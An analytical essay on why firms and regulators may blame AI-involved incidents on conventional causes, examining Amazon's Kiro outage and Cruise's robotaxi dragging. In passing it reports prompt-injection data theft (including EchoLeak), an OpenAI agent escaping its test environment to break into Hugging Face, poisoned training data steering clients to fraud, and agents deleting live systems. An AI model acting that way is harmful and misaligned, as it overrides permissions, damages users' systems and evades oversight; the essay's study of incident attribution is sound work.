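# Why vendors, operators and regulators may attribute AI-involved incidents to conventional causes

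## How an incident gets an official cause, and who gains from which cause

An AI-involved incident is a failure or accident in which an AI component was part of the chain of events, whether or not it was at fault. The attribution of an incident is the public or official statement of what caused it. Some attributions name the AI component, while others give a conventional cause, one that leaves the AI out, such as a hardware failure, the weather, an ordinary software bug, a misconfiguration or a human error. Conventional causes are often correct, since computers, aircraft and power grids failed for all of these reasons long before they used machine learning. But the organisations that write attributions usually have money or reputation at stake, and a conventional cause may harm each of them less, whether they are the vendor (which makes or sells the system), the operator (which runs it) or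 the regulator (the public body that approves or supervises it).

In 2023, the families of deceased patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, an algorithm that they allege denied care physicians had approved. Killoran and Park (2026) report both positions in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*. The families allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still open in April 2026. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because a reviewer can sign every decision and still follow the algorithm almost every time.

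### Who writes the cause

The operator usually writes the first account, because its staff notice the failure, restore the service and hold the local records. They draw up an internal review, or post-mortem, which the company may publish in full, in part or not at all. The vendor contributes an analysis of its own component, which the operator has little means of checking if the component is a proprietary model. A regulator can open its own inquiry or rely on what the firms submit. Any court ruling comes last, often years later. As Killoran and Park note, courts ask which people made which decisions under what obligations, so a judgment can settle who pays without settling whether the model malfunctioned.

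Regulators also have a stake in which cause is recorded. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. They warn that regulators may have "perverse incentives" to avoid soliciting reports that could reflect badly on their own reputations. This warning is about collecting reports, but it plausibly extends to attributing causes, because an agency that approved a system would also look bad if the system proved defective. Some industries therefore give the inquiry to a separate body. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority, so it has no approvals to defend. It allows outside experts and interested parties to participate, which gives firms a reason to cooperate but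 also brings them close to the evidence.

Even an investigator with nothing at stake has to choose which causes to name, because most incidents have several contributing causes, meaning conditions without which the incident would not have happened or would have been milder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this approach from accident research to agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands. In one of its examples, an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and then sends a user's private information to a third party. An attacker wrote the instructions, the vendor's software failed to filter them out, the model treated text on a page as an order, and the operator may have given the agent more access than the task required. These can all be true at once, so a press release could mention only the attacker,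 or only the access settings, without saying anything false.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by experiment for systems of several agents working together, and disputes the common assumption that each failure has one determinate cause. Some reporting forms allow for more than one cause. The form proposed by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). News headlines and company status pages rarely have room for this distinction, so the people writing them have to choose which cause to name.

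### What an AI finding costs

An AI finding tends to be expensive because it applies beyond the incident itself. An employer can respond to a technician's mistake by retraining or dismissing one person, but if a model misread a sensor, every other installation of that model may have the same weakness, and the finding affects all of the vendor's customers at once. The table lists the main stakes, two of which depend on contract terms. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover specified losses of the other, and an AI exclusion is an insurance clause that removes cover for losses arising from AI.

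| Party | What an AI finding can cost | When an AI finding can help |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Damages, payments under indemnities, lost sales of the same product elsewhere | When another firm supplied the model |
| Operator | Damages, insurance cover (if the policy has an AI exclusion), duties to disclose, suspension of a service it depends on | When the contract lets it recover its losses from the vendor |
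| Regulator | Doubt about an approval it has already given | When it is seeking wider powers |

These costs fit into a simple decision rule. Let A be the cost to a party of an AI finding and C the cost of a conventional one. Let p be the chance that somebody later exposes the AI's part in the incident, and F the further cost to the party if that happens. The party prefers the conventional cause when

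A > C + pF

The left side is the cost of naming the AI now, and the right side is the cost of the conventional account plus the expected cost of discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is $40 million, C is $10 million and F is $60 million. The conventional cause is then cheaper whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.2 its expected cost is $22 million, which saves the party $18 million. At p = 0.7 its expected cost is $52 million, which is $12 million more than naming the AI. F must include both the AI costs that the party had put off and any punishment for putting them off. If the AI's role is discovered, the party in this example pays $70 million in total, $30 million more than if it had named the AI at the start.

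The threshold is (A − C)/F. Doubling F to $120 million lowers it to 0.25, so candour is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is above 25%. If F is only $25 million, less than the $30 million gap between A and C, the conventional cause is cheaper even when exposure is certain.

Low values of F are probably common, because the rule covers choices among defensible accounts as well as lies. A company that invents a hardware fault risks a fraud case, but if a permission was misconfigured and an agent misused it, a company that reports only the misconfiguration has said nothing untrue. A later investigator can add the agent's role without showing that anyone deceived the public. The incentive is therefore likely to influence which true cause a party selects more often than it leads a party to invent one.

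Data-breach law offers a parallel. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules. Companies then didn't report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key along with the data, which a literal reading of the law allowed. Wei and Heim cite research that found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole.

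The rule is a simplification. Nobody drafting a statement knows p precisely, and the drafters may care more about their own jobs than about the firm's total losses. The rule also leaves out recurrence. If the AI caused the failure and engineers repair something else, the failure may well happen again, so a firm has good reason to find the true cause internally even when it publishes another one. The rule also doesn't imply that parties will generally hide AI involvement. Where A is smaller than C, blaming the AI is more convenient. An institution accused of negligence may prefer to suggest that "the algorithm made the decision", a deflection that Killoran and Park warn against because it shields the people who designed and deployed the system.

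### Why a mostly accurate record can miss half the AI incidents

Even infrequent misattribution can distort estimates of how often AI fails. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 incidents occur in a year, that AI was involved in 20 of them, and that investigators attribute 10 of those 20 to conventional causes. The record then contains 990 conventional attributions, of which 10, or about 1%, are wrong. But it lists only half of the AI-involved incidents, so an insurer or safety agency that relies on it will underestimate their frequency by half.

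Random checks would do little to correct this. An auditor who re-examined 100 of the 990 conventional cases would expect to find one mislabelled incident, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none. The search is much easier if the auditor knows which systems contained an AI component. If 100 of the 1,000 incidents occurred in such systems, and 10 of those are already recorded as AI-involved, then the 10 hidden cases are among the other 90, an error rate of 11%.

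The arithmetic also counsels against suspicion in the single case. A conventional attribution is, taken alone, very weak evidence that anybody has concealed anything.

### Detection, attribution, disclosure

An incident appears in a public database of AI incidents only after people have detected it, attributed it at least partly to an AI component, and disclosed that attribution.

Some incidents are missed at the first step, detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of those incidents, even though cloud services are closely instrumented. When harm is spread thinly over many people, the vendor and operator may have no sign of it until someone complains.

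The best figures on disclosure come from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with listed companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and afterwards. The companies reported 33 of those incidents, or 1.7%. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company's filings did not mention even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing.

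Those numbers do not show that companies broke the law. American securities rules require disclosure of material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one failed product feature is rarely material to a company the size of Alphabet or Amazon. It is more telling that firms had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they had provided the AI system, but in 24% of those where they had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may cover AI risks under general warnings about product defects. If so, these firms describe the risk in conventional terms before any incident occurs.

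Someone, usually a journalist, had already connected each of the 9,001 incidents with AI. The study, like any other that starts from these databases, therefore cannot count incidents that somebody put down to weather or operator error. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that databases built from news capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Raw counts could also rise because people report incidents more readily, because they use AI more widely, or because each use does harm more often. Legal duties to report remain narrow, so official records do not yet make up for what the databases miss.

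### The records an investigator needs

The middle stage of the funnel depends on evidence that many organisations do not keep. Ezell and colleagues identify three groups of records for incidents involving agents. The first is the agent's logs, which record the prompts it received, the outside material it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. The second is documentation of the system, especially the exact version of the model and the changes since the previous one. The third describes the tools the agent could use, including its permissions and any errors the tools returned.

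When an agent appears to have deleted the wrong files, an investigator needs its logs to establish that it issued the command and the model version to rerun the task under the same conditions. The investigator also needs the agent's permissions to tell whether it got around a restriction or used access that an administrator had granted by mistake. That distinction may determine whether the official cause is "the AI" or "misconfiguration".

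Public information can be too limited to establish an incident's cause, as with EchoLeak, a security flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories describe what could happen but omit the details that would explain why the model complied, so Ezell and colleagues could offer only candidate causes.

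Investigators can also lose evidence through delay. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Such terms have good privacy reasons behind them, but if an inquiry opens in the second month after an incident, the central record may no longer exist.

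Even a log that survives can mislead investigators. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often record an agent's actions on a user's behalf exactly as they record the user's own. The usual cause, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), is that organisations let agents work under a person's credentials. Every later log then shows that person's name, so an investigator acting in good faith will conclude that the person made the mistake. The problem appears to be widespread. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

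Vendors, operators and regulators also have unequal access to the evidence. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) work through a hypothetical case in which a financial firm uses a vendor's agent that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The vendor can examine the model and its training data, and traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has prompts, logs and permission checks, which are enough for a conclusion of medium confidence. The regulator sees only the agent's outputs and whatever the vendor and the firm hand over. The vendor has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates, so the regulator cannot confirm that it is testing the system that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable and timestamped link between a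 behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it, but no standard mechanism for this exists yet.

The vendor often holds the best evidence for a finding that would harm it more than anyone else, and the affected party may not know which vendor to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the attack was attributed to the agent only when the two companies' investigations connected.

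### Telling motive from ignorance

Missing records and financial motives both make people more likely to attribute an incident to a conventional cause. Conventional causes leave traces that engineers have long known how to read, such as a failed disk or an employee's username beside a command. An AI component's contribution may leave no trace unless someone planned to capture it. Even an organisation with no stake in the outcome would therefore under-report AI involvement, so consistent errors in favour of conventional causes do not prove that anyone wanted them.

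Even with good records, investigators can be genuinely unsure what caused an incident. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests methods for finding the source of a failure in the logs of cooperating agents. A language model that screened the logs directly identified the responsible agent in 53% of the hand-crafted test cases but the decisive step in only 19%. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company had full access to the model but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI was explaining a fault in its own model and had little to gain from being vague about which change was to blame.

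Documents that emerge later can help distinguish motivated misattribution from honest error. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to defect investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, when its document requirements were unclear. The manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and disputed that the problems concerned safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the issues the agency had identified. A denial followed by a recall on the same grounds calls for an explanation, though it does not prove that the denial was dishonest, because the engineers may have learned more in the meantime.

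A firm can arrange not to learn whether AI contributed to an incident. It can decide in advance to keep logs for only a week, or put lawyers in charge of an inquiry so that its engineers write little down. The firm may then truthfully say that it found no sign of AI involvement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and states that there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

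The useful evidence is which records a party held when it made its statement, and which it had earlier chosen not to keep. If its own logs showed the AI's part and the statement left it out, motive is a better explanation than honest error. If the logs never existed, the next thing to establish is who set the retention period, and whether they did so for cost, for privacy or on legal advice. A prompt correction after new evidence arrives suggests honest error. Internal messages and earlier drafts of the statement would often show which explanation is right, but outsiders seldom see them unless a regulator or a court compels the firm to produce them.

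## Amazon's coding agent and the December 2025 cloud outage

Amazon is an exception, because insiders have told reporters about some AI-involved incidents there and reporters have seen internal drafts about others. The first incident occurred in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Engineers were using Kiro, a coding agent Amazon had launched that July, to change a live system. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, then went down in a region of mainland China, reportedly for 13 hours.

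### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times published the story on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. GeekWire, a technology news site, covered both their account and Amazon's. The sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" (the computing resources on which the system ran). Several employees said this was the second disruption in recent months to involve the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had the same level of permissions as human operators, and nobody had to review their changes.

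Amazon replied the next day on its corporate website, in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", "not AI as the story claims". Someone had wrongly configured a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can act under. Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer enquired about it.

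The better-known phrase "user error, not AI error" comes from Amazon's comments to the Financial Times. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* repeats it and also quotes the company calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

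The two accounts are mostly compatible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment, the live system that customers use. In its post, Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the post does not contradict the 13-hour figure. The sharpest dispute was over the second event. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The denial was therefore accurate about AWS, although many readers would have taken it to mean that there had been no second event.

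Outsiders can't check either side's evidence. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented Amazon, which had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October. Amazon never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The deletion probably did happen, though, because four people described it and Amazon did not deny it, even though it disputed other details of the story at length.

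Public databases can also err towards blaming the AI. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes Kiro as having malfunctioned and made "unauthorized changes". Neither the employees' account nor Amazon's supports calling the changes unauthorised. The employees said that engineers had let Kiro make them, and Amazon said that the permissions were too broad, which implies that the system allowed them.

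### Would a person have deleted the environment?

Amazon is right that the permissions mattered. If the role had been narrower, AWS would have refused the command and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. People with too much access also cause outages. The technology writer Om Malik cites Facebook's 2021 outage, which took down Instagram and WhatsApp for six hours after an engineer ran a command that a colleague should have reviewed first.

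A similar case, in which the user had no AI product to protect, also supports Amazon's explanation. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks that should have stopped the deletion.

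If the employees' account is correct, the misconfigured access and Kiro's choice to delete rather than make a smaller repair were both necessary for this outage, so both contributed to it. If Kiro had proposed a smaller repair, the misconfigured role might have gone unnoticed for months. In its post, Amazon named only the misconfigured access as a cause.

To call the AI's involvement a coincidence is a stronger claim than to say that a person could have made the same mistake. Let h be the chance that an engineer with these permissions and this task would delete the environment, and a the chance that Kiro would. The statement that a manual action could cause the same issue is true whenever h is above zero. For the agent's involvement to be a coincidence, a and h would have to be about equal. If a is larger, the share of the risk that comes from using the agent is

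(a − h) / a

Suppose, with invented figures, that Kiro would delete the environment once in 1,000 such tasks and an engineer once in 10,000. Using Kiro instead of the engineer then accounts for 90% of the risk. If the engineer would do it once in 1,250 tasks, the share falls to 20%. An agent with the same deletion rate per task as an engineer will still cause ten times as many deletions if it completes ten times as many tasks. Nobody has published either rate for Kiro's tasks, although Amazon could presumably estimate both from its own logs.

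AWS's advice to its customers suggests that a is larger than h. In security guidance from April 2026, AWS explains that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because human judgment serves as a safeguard, and that an agent with the same credentials operates "without that judgment at machine speed". In one of its examples, an agent meant to clean up temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls such agents a "qualitative shift" in how software operates. This advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

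The best argument for Amazon's side also comes from the guidance, under which customers should assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and design those permissions around the damage they could accept. By that standard, whoever let Kiro use the broad role made the avoidable mistake, and the agent's deletion was a foreseeable result. This is a good reason to fix the permissions first, but the agent is still relevant to the cause, since the standard exists only because agents act unpredictably.

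Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon has not explained what happened to that request in December. The answer could change how much blame the user deserves. The engineer may have read and approved a proposal to delete the environment, which would make "user error" a fair description, or may have allowed Kiro in advance to act without asking, in which case no person considered the deletion. The senior employee's remark about the lack of human intervention suggests the second possibility, and a log of the approvals would settle the question.

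### What the new safeguards imply

Amazon reported adding "numerous safeguards," which suggests that the misconfigured role was not the only weakness. It named one of them, mandatory peer review for production access, which requires a second person to approve a change before it reaches the live system. The rule fits Amazon's explanation because review would catch a bad decision by an engineer as well as one by an agent, but it fits the employees' explanation equally well because it adds the human judgment that agents lack, according to AWS's guidance.

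The rule is therefore weak evidence about the part the AI played. Companies often tighten several controls after an incident, including some that had little to do with it. The rule does show that Amazon saw a problem beyond one badly configured role, because someone could change a production system without a colleague's agreement. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

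Amazon's explanation also falls somewhat short of its own advice on investigating incidents. AWS's *Five whys*, a guide to finding root causes by repeatedly asking why something happened, warns that a finding of "human error" may indicate a missing check, and tells investigators to ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists it as bad practice to identify only human errors without providing training or automation to prevent them. Amazon avoided that bad practice by adding preventive measures, but its public account does not explain why engineers let an agent work alone on a live system.

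Pressure to use the tool is one possible reason. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. No published evidence connects that goal to the December decision, and weak review was common outside Amazon too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In it, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. If about half of developers sometimes skip the check, a company that gives them agents should expect the same lapse, which makes "user error" a poor description of it.

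AWS has since made such incidents easier to attribute. In March 2026, it began labeling requests that reach its services through its own managed connectors for AI tools, so that customers can set different rules for agents and people. But an agent that runs ordinary commands on a developer's computer bypasses the connectors, so its requests carry no such label.

The team that runs Kiro's own service also limits what an agent can do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written by a Kiro developer, describes an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Reading accounts for 96.9% of its tool calls, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings. The team gives this agent less freedom than engineers reportedly gave theirs in the Cost Explorer incident in China. Read-only access suits diagnostic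 work anyway, so the arrangement does not prove that the team learned from the December outage.

### The March 2026 documents

Amazon's online store, which is a separate business from AWS, had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During the longest, shoppers could not check out, view their accounts or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents. A document prepared for a meeting on 10 March initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions and CNBC also reported the deletion, so there is little doubt that it happened.

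Amazon published another correction on 11 March. The company maintains that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools "in any way", that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. It also notes that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial assertions.

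The cause could hardly be unrelated to AI if the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon may mean that the advice only started the incident, while weak safeguards made it serious. That would be a reasonable way to prioritize repairs, but the advice would still be a contributing cause unless the engineer would have made the same change without it. That exception is more plausible here than in December, since an engineer who read the outdated wiki directly might have been misled in the same way. The AI's role was also smaller than in December, because it gave advice and a person acted on it.

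Amazon's reply concerns a few outages within one week, whereas the reference deleted from the draft concerned a trend over several months. AI tools may have played a part in only one of the March outages even if AI-assisted changes had contributed to earlier ones. Amazon didn't address the longer trend or explain the deletion in its post.

The deletion may have corrected an innocent mistake, if the person who drafted the paper had assumed that AI was a factor and colleagues who had examined the incidents knew that it was not. Alternatively, someone may have considered the reference accurate but embarrassing, especially three weeks after the dispute over Kiro. The paper was for an internal meeting, where a company has good reason to be frank about causes, but the people who wrote it could have expected it to leak, as it did. Amazon has published neither the comments on the draft nor the reviews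 of the individual incidents.

Other material from the same weeks suggests that managers were concerned about AI-assisted changes. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the store's infrastructure, acknowledged in a note to staff that the company had not yet fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that one of the outages was related to Amazon's AI coding assistant Q. NDTV also described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, which required engineers to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment.

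The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The denial is compatible with the reset if the two-review rule applied to every change in those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. With a general rule like this, Amazon would also not have to state how much of the problem came from AI.

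### What Amazon stood to lose

Amazon built the agent, ran it, investigated the December outage and wrote the public account, so there was no separate operator who could have blamed the tool, as some AI vendors' customers have done. No outside party had both the evidence and a reason to publish it, so whether the agent's role became public depended mainly on employees talking to reporters.

The outage cost Amazon little because it interrupted only one reporting tool in one region, and no customer enquired about it. Damages and contract claims therefore can't explain much of Amazon's reaction. Blaming AI would probably have harmed almost nothing but Amazon's reputation, which makes this an unusually clear example of the reputational incentive to blame conventional causes.

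Amazon has a strong commercial interest in its reputation for AI. It sells Kiro by subscription and advises other businesses on using agents safely. AWS earned $12.5 billion in operating income in the last quarter of 2025, and GeekWire reports that much of Amazon's planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 was for AI infrastructure. In August 2026 Amazon added Kiro Crew to the product line (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development*, 2026). A customer who believed that Kiro had chosen to delete a live system would have reason to hesitate before letting such a product run overnight.

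Amazon has been less defensive about larger failures with conventional causes. In October 2025, an AWS outage of about 15 hours disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and the company blamed a bug in its own automation software. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Corey Quinn, a consultant who has followed AWS for years, contrasts the two public corrections about AI with Amazon's usual practice of posting a short notice on a status page and, for serious outages, a summary of what went wrong. He could not recall the company ever publicly demanding a correction about a routine disruption.

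This contrast suggests that Amazon was more sensitive about AI than about outages. The corrections could still be right, because a company that sincerely believed a widely repeated story was false would also respond forcefully. Quinn also made the comparison from memory, and newspapers may rarely have made claims about ordinary outages that Amazon wanted to contest.

Customers may also judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's. Malik cites a 2022 study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, which found that people expect machines to perform without fault and judge an AI more punitively when it errs. He also cites research which found that customers respond more negatively when a self-service machine fails than when an employee does, and that empathy softens their anger only towards the employee. If software buyers react the same way, attributing an outage to "user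 error" harms a company less than attributing the same outage to "AI error".

### How companies explain bad results

Researchers began studying how companies explain poor performance long before AI was a possible explanation. In *Attributions in the Board Room*, James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) coded the causes given in 181 letters to shareholders from 1972, a good year for American business, and 1974, a bad one. Companies attributed unfavourable results more often than favourable ones to causes that were external, temporary and beyond their control. Bettman and Weitz could not establish that managers gave these explanations to protect themselves. Managers plan for success, so they may sincerely believe that an unexpected outside event caused bad results.

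In *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (1984), Gerald Salancik and James Meindl examined the explanations that 18 American corporations gave their shareholders over 18 years, and found a different pattern. Companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than stable companies did, and were reluctant to blame poor results on their environment. Salancik and Meindl concluded that managers at the unstable companies wanted to appear in control. An excuse may reduce the blame for one bad year, but it also suggests that managers cannot prevent another bad year.

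Admitting fault may even benefit a company. *Mea Culpa* (Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants read a fictitious company's explanation of bad results. They thought better of the company when it gave internal, controllable causes. The paper also analyses the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years. Companies that explained negative events by such causes had higher share prices a year later. This second result is a correlation, and well-managed companies may be both more willing to admit mistakes and more likely to recover from them.

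Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which is an internal and easily controllable cause, instead of following the familiar pattern of blaming outsiders. It therefore accepted the kind of responsibility that Lee and colleagues found to be rewarded. An agent's poor judgment is also an internal cause when the company built the agent, but it seems harder to control, and every other customer of the product is exposed to it. Of the two internal causes, Amazon named the one it could more convincingly claim to have fixed.

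The same research suggests that a fuller account might not have hurt Amazon much. The company could have reported that engineers gave an agent too much access, that the agent deleted a live system, and that a colleague must now review such changes. Those causes are all internal, and Amazon can control the access and the review. The evidence is indirect, since the three studies are about company results in general and none tests what happens when a company admits a fault in a product it is trying to sell.

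## Cruise's account of its October 2023 robotaxi crash

Amazon never released the internal reviews that could settle the disputes about its outages. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), disclosed far more after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. In January 2024, it published two investigations it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators and the press, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Readers can use these reports to compare what Cruise's staff knew at a given hour with what they were telling people.

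### What the software misjudged

At 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision but did not account for that possibility when planning the car's own route, so the car did not slow down. The software then recognised the woman only intermittently as she tumbled. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. It would have had to start braking at about the moment she landed in its lane to avoid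 her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The software's response after the impact is harder to defend. It had to work out what kind of collision had occurred, because a serious one called for an emergency stop and a milder one for pulling over. The car's lidar (laser sensors) could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that the side of the car had hit her, so it chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car halted for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

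The car stopped again because the system treated a difference in how far one rear wheel had turned as a malfunction. The software never recognised that a person was under the car. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over, so the woman could have been dragged much further. In Exponent's comparison, an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

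Exponent found that the root cause of the dragging was the system's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, and that the map error contributed. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the system apparently ran as designed and still misclassified the collision. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which also redacted parts of the published analysis.

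### How a true statement became an incomplete one

The first news reports and a statement from the city's fire department blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. Cruise's executives set out to correct the early accounts, and one wrote that the company was "under siege".

Cruise's account was right about the first impact. The Nissan knocked the woman into the Cruise car's path, but that does not explain why the car started moving again after it had stopped, dragging her. Cruise presented the cause of the collision as the cause of the whole incident. This was easy to defend because the dragging would not have happened without the Nissan either.

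Cruise's staff at first left out the car's second movement because they did not know about it. At 12:16 a.m. communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told a company chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved again. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff posted the full 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the car dragging the pedestrian.

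Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m., considered amending the public statement and decided against it. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the line about a complete stop into the afternoon, although many people at Cruise knew by then that it was false. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published it.

On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman, as a city politician had told him. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the allegation the next day.

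### What each regulator heard

Cruise contacted several public bodies on 3 October, and they learned of the dragging at different times.

| Audience | Cruise's first account | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, played without interruption | From the video, on 3 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A summary and a video that cut out | From the full video, which Cruise sent on 3 October |
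| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A summary and a video whose ending is disputed | From NHTSA, probably by 10 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the second movement | From the full video, on 19 October at the latest |
| Press | A statement that the car stopped immediately | From a city politician, through Forbes, on 6 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team prepared an answer in case officials asked about it, but planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". During the meeting, Wood's internet connection interrupted the video. He also paused it at the impact to take questions and did not restart it, and nobody described the part that the officials had missed.

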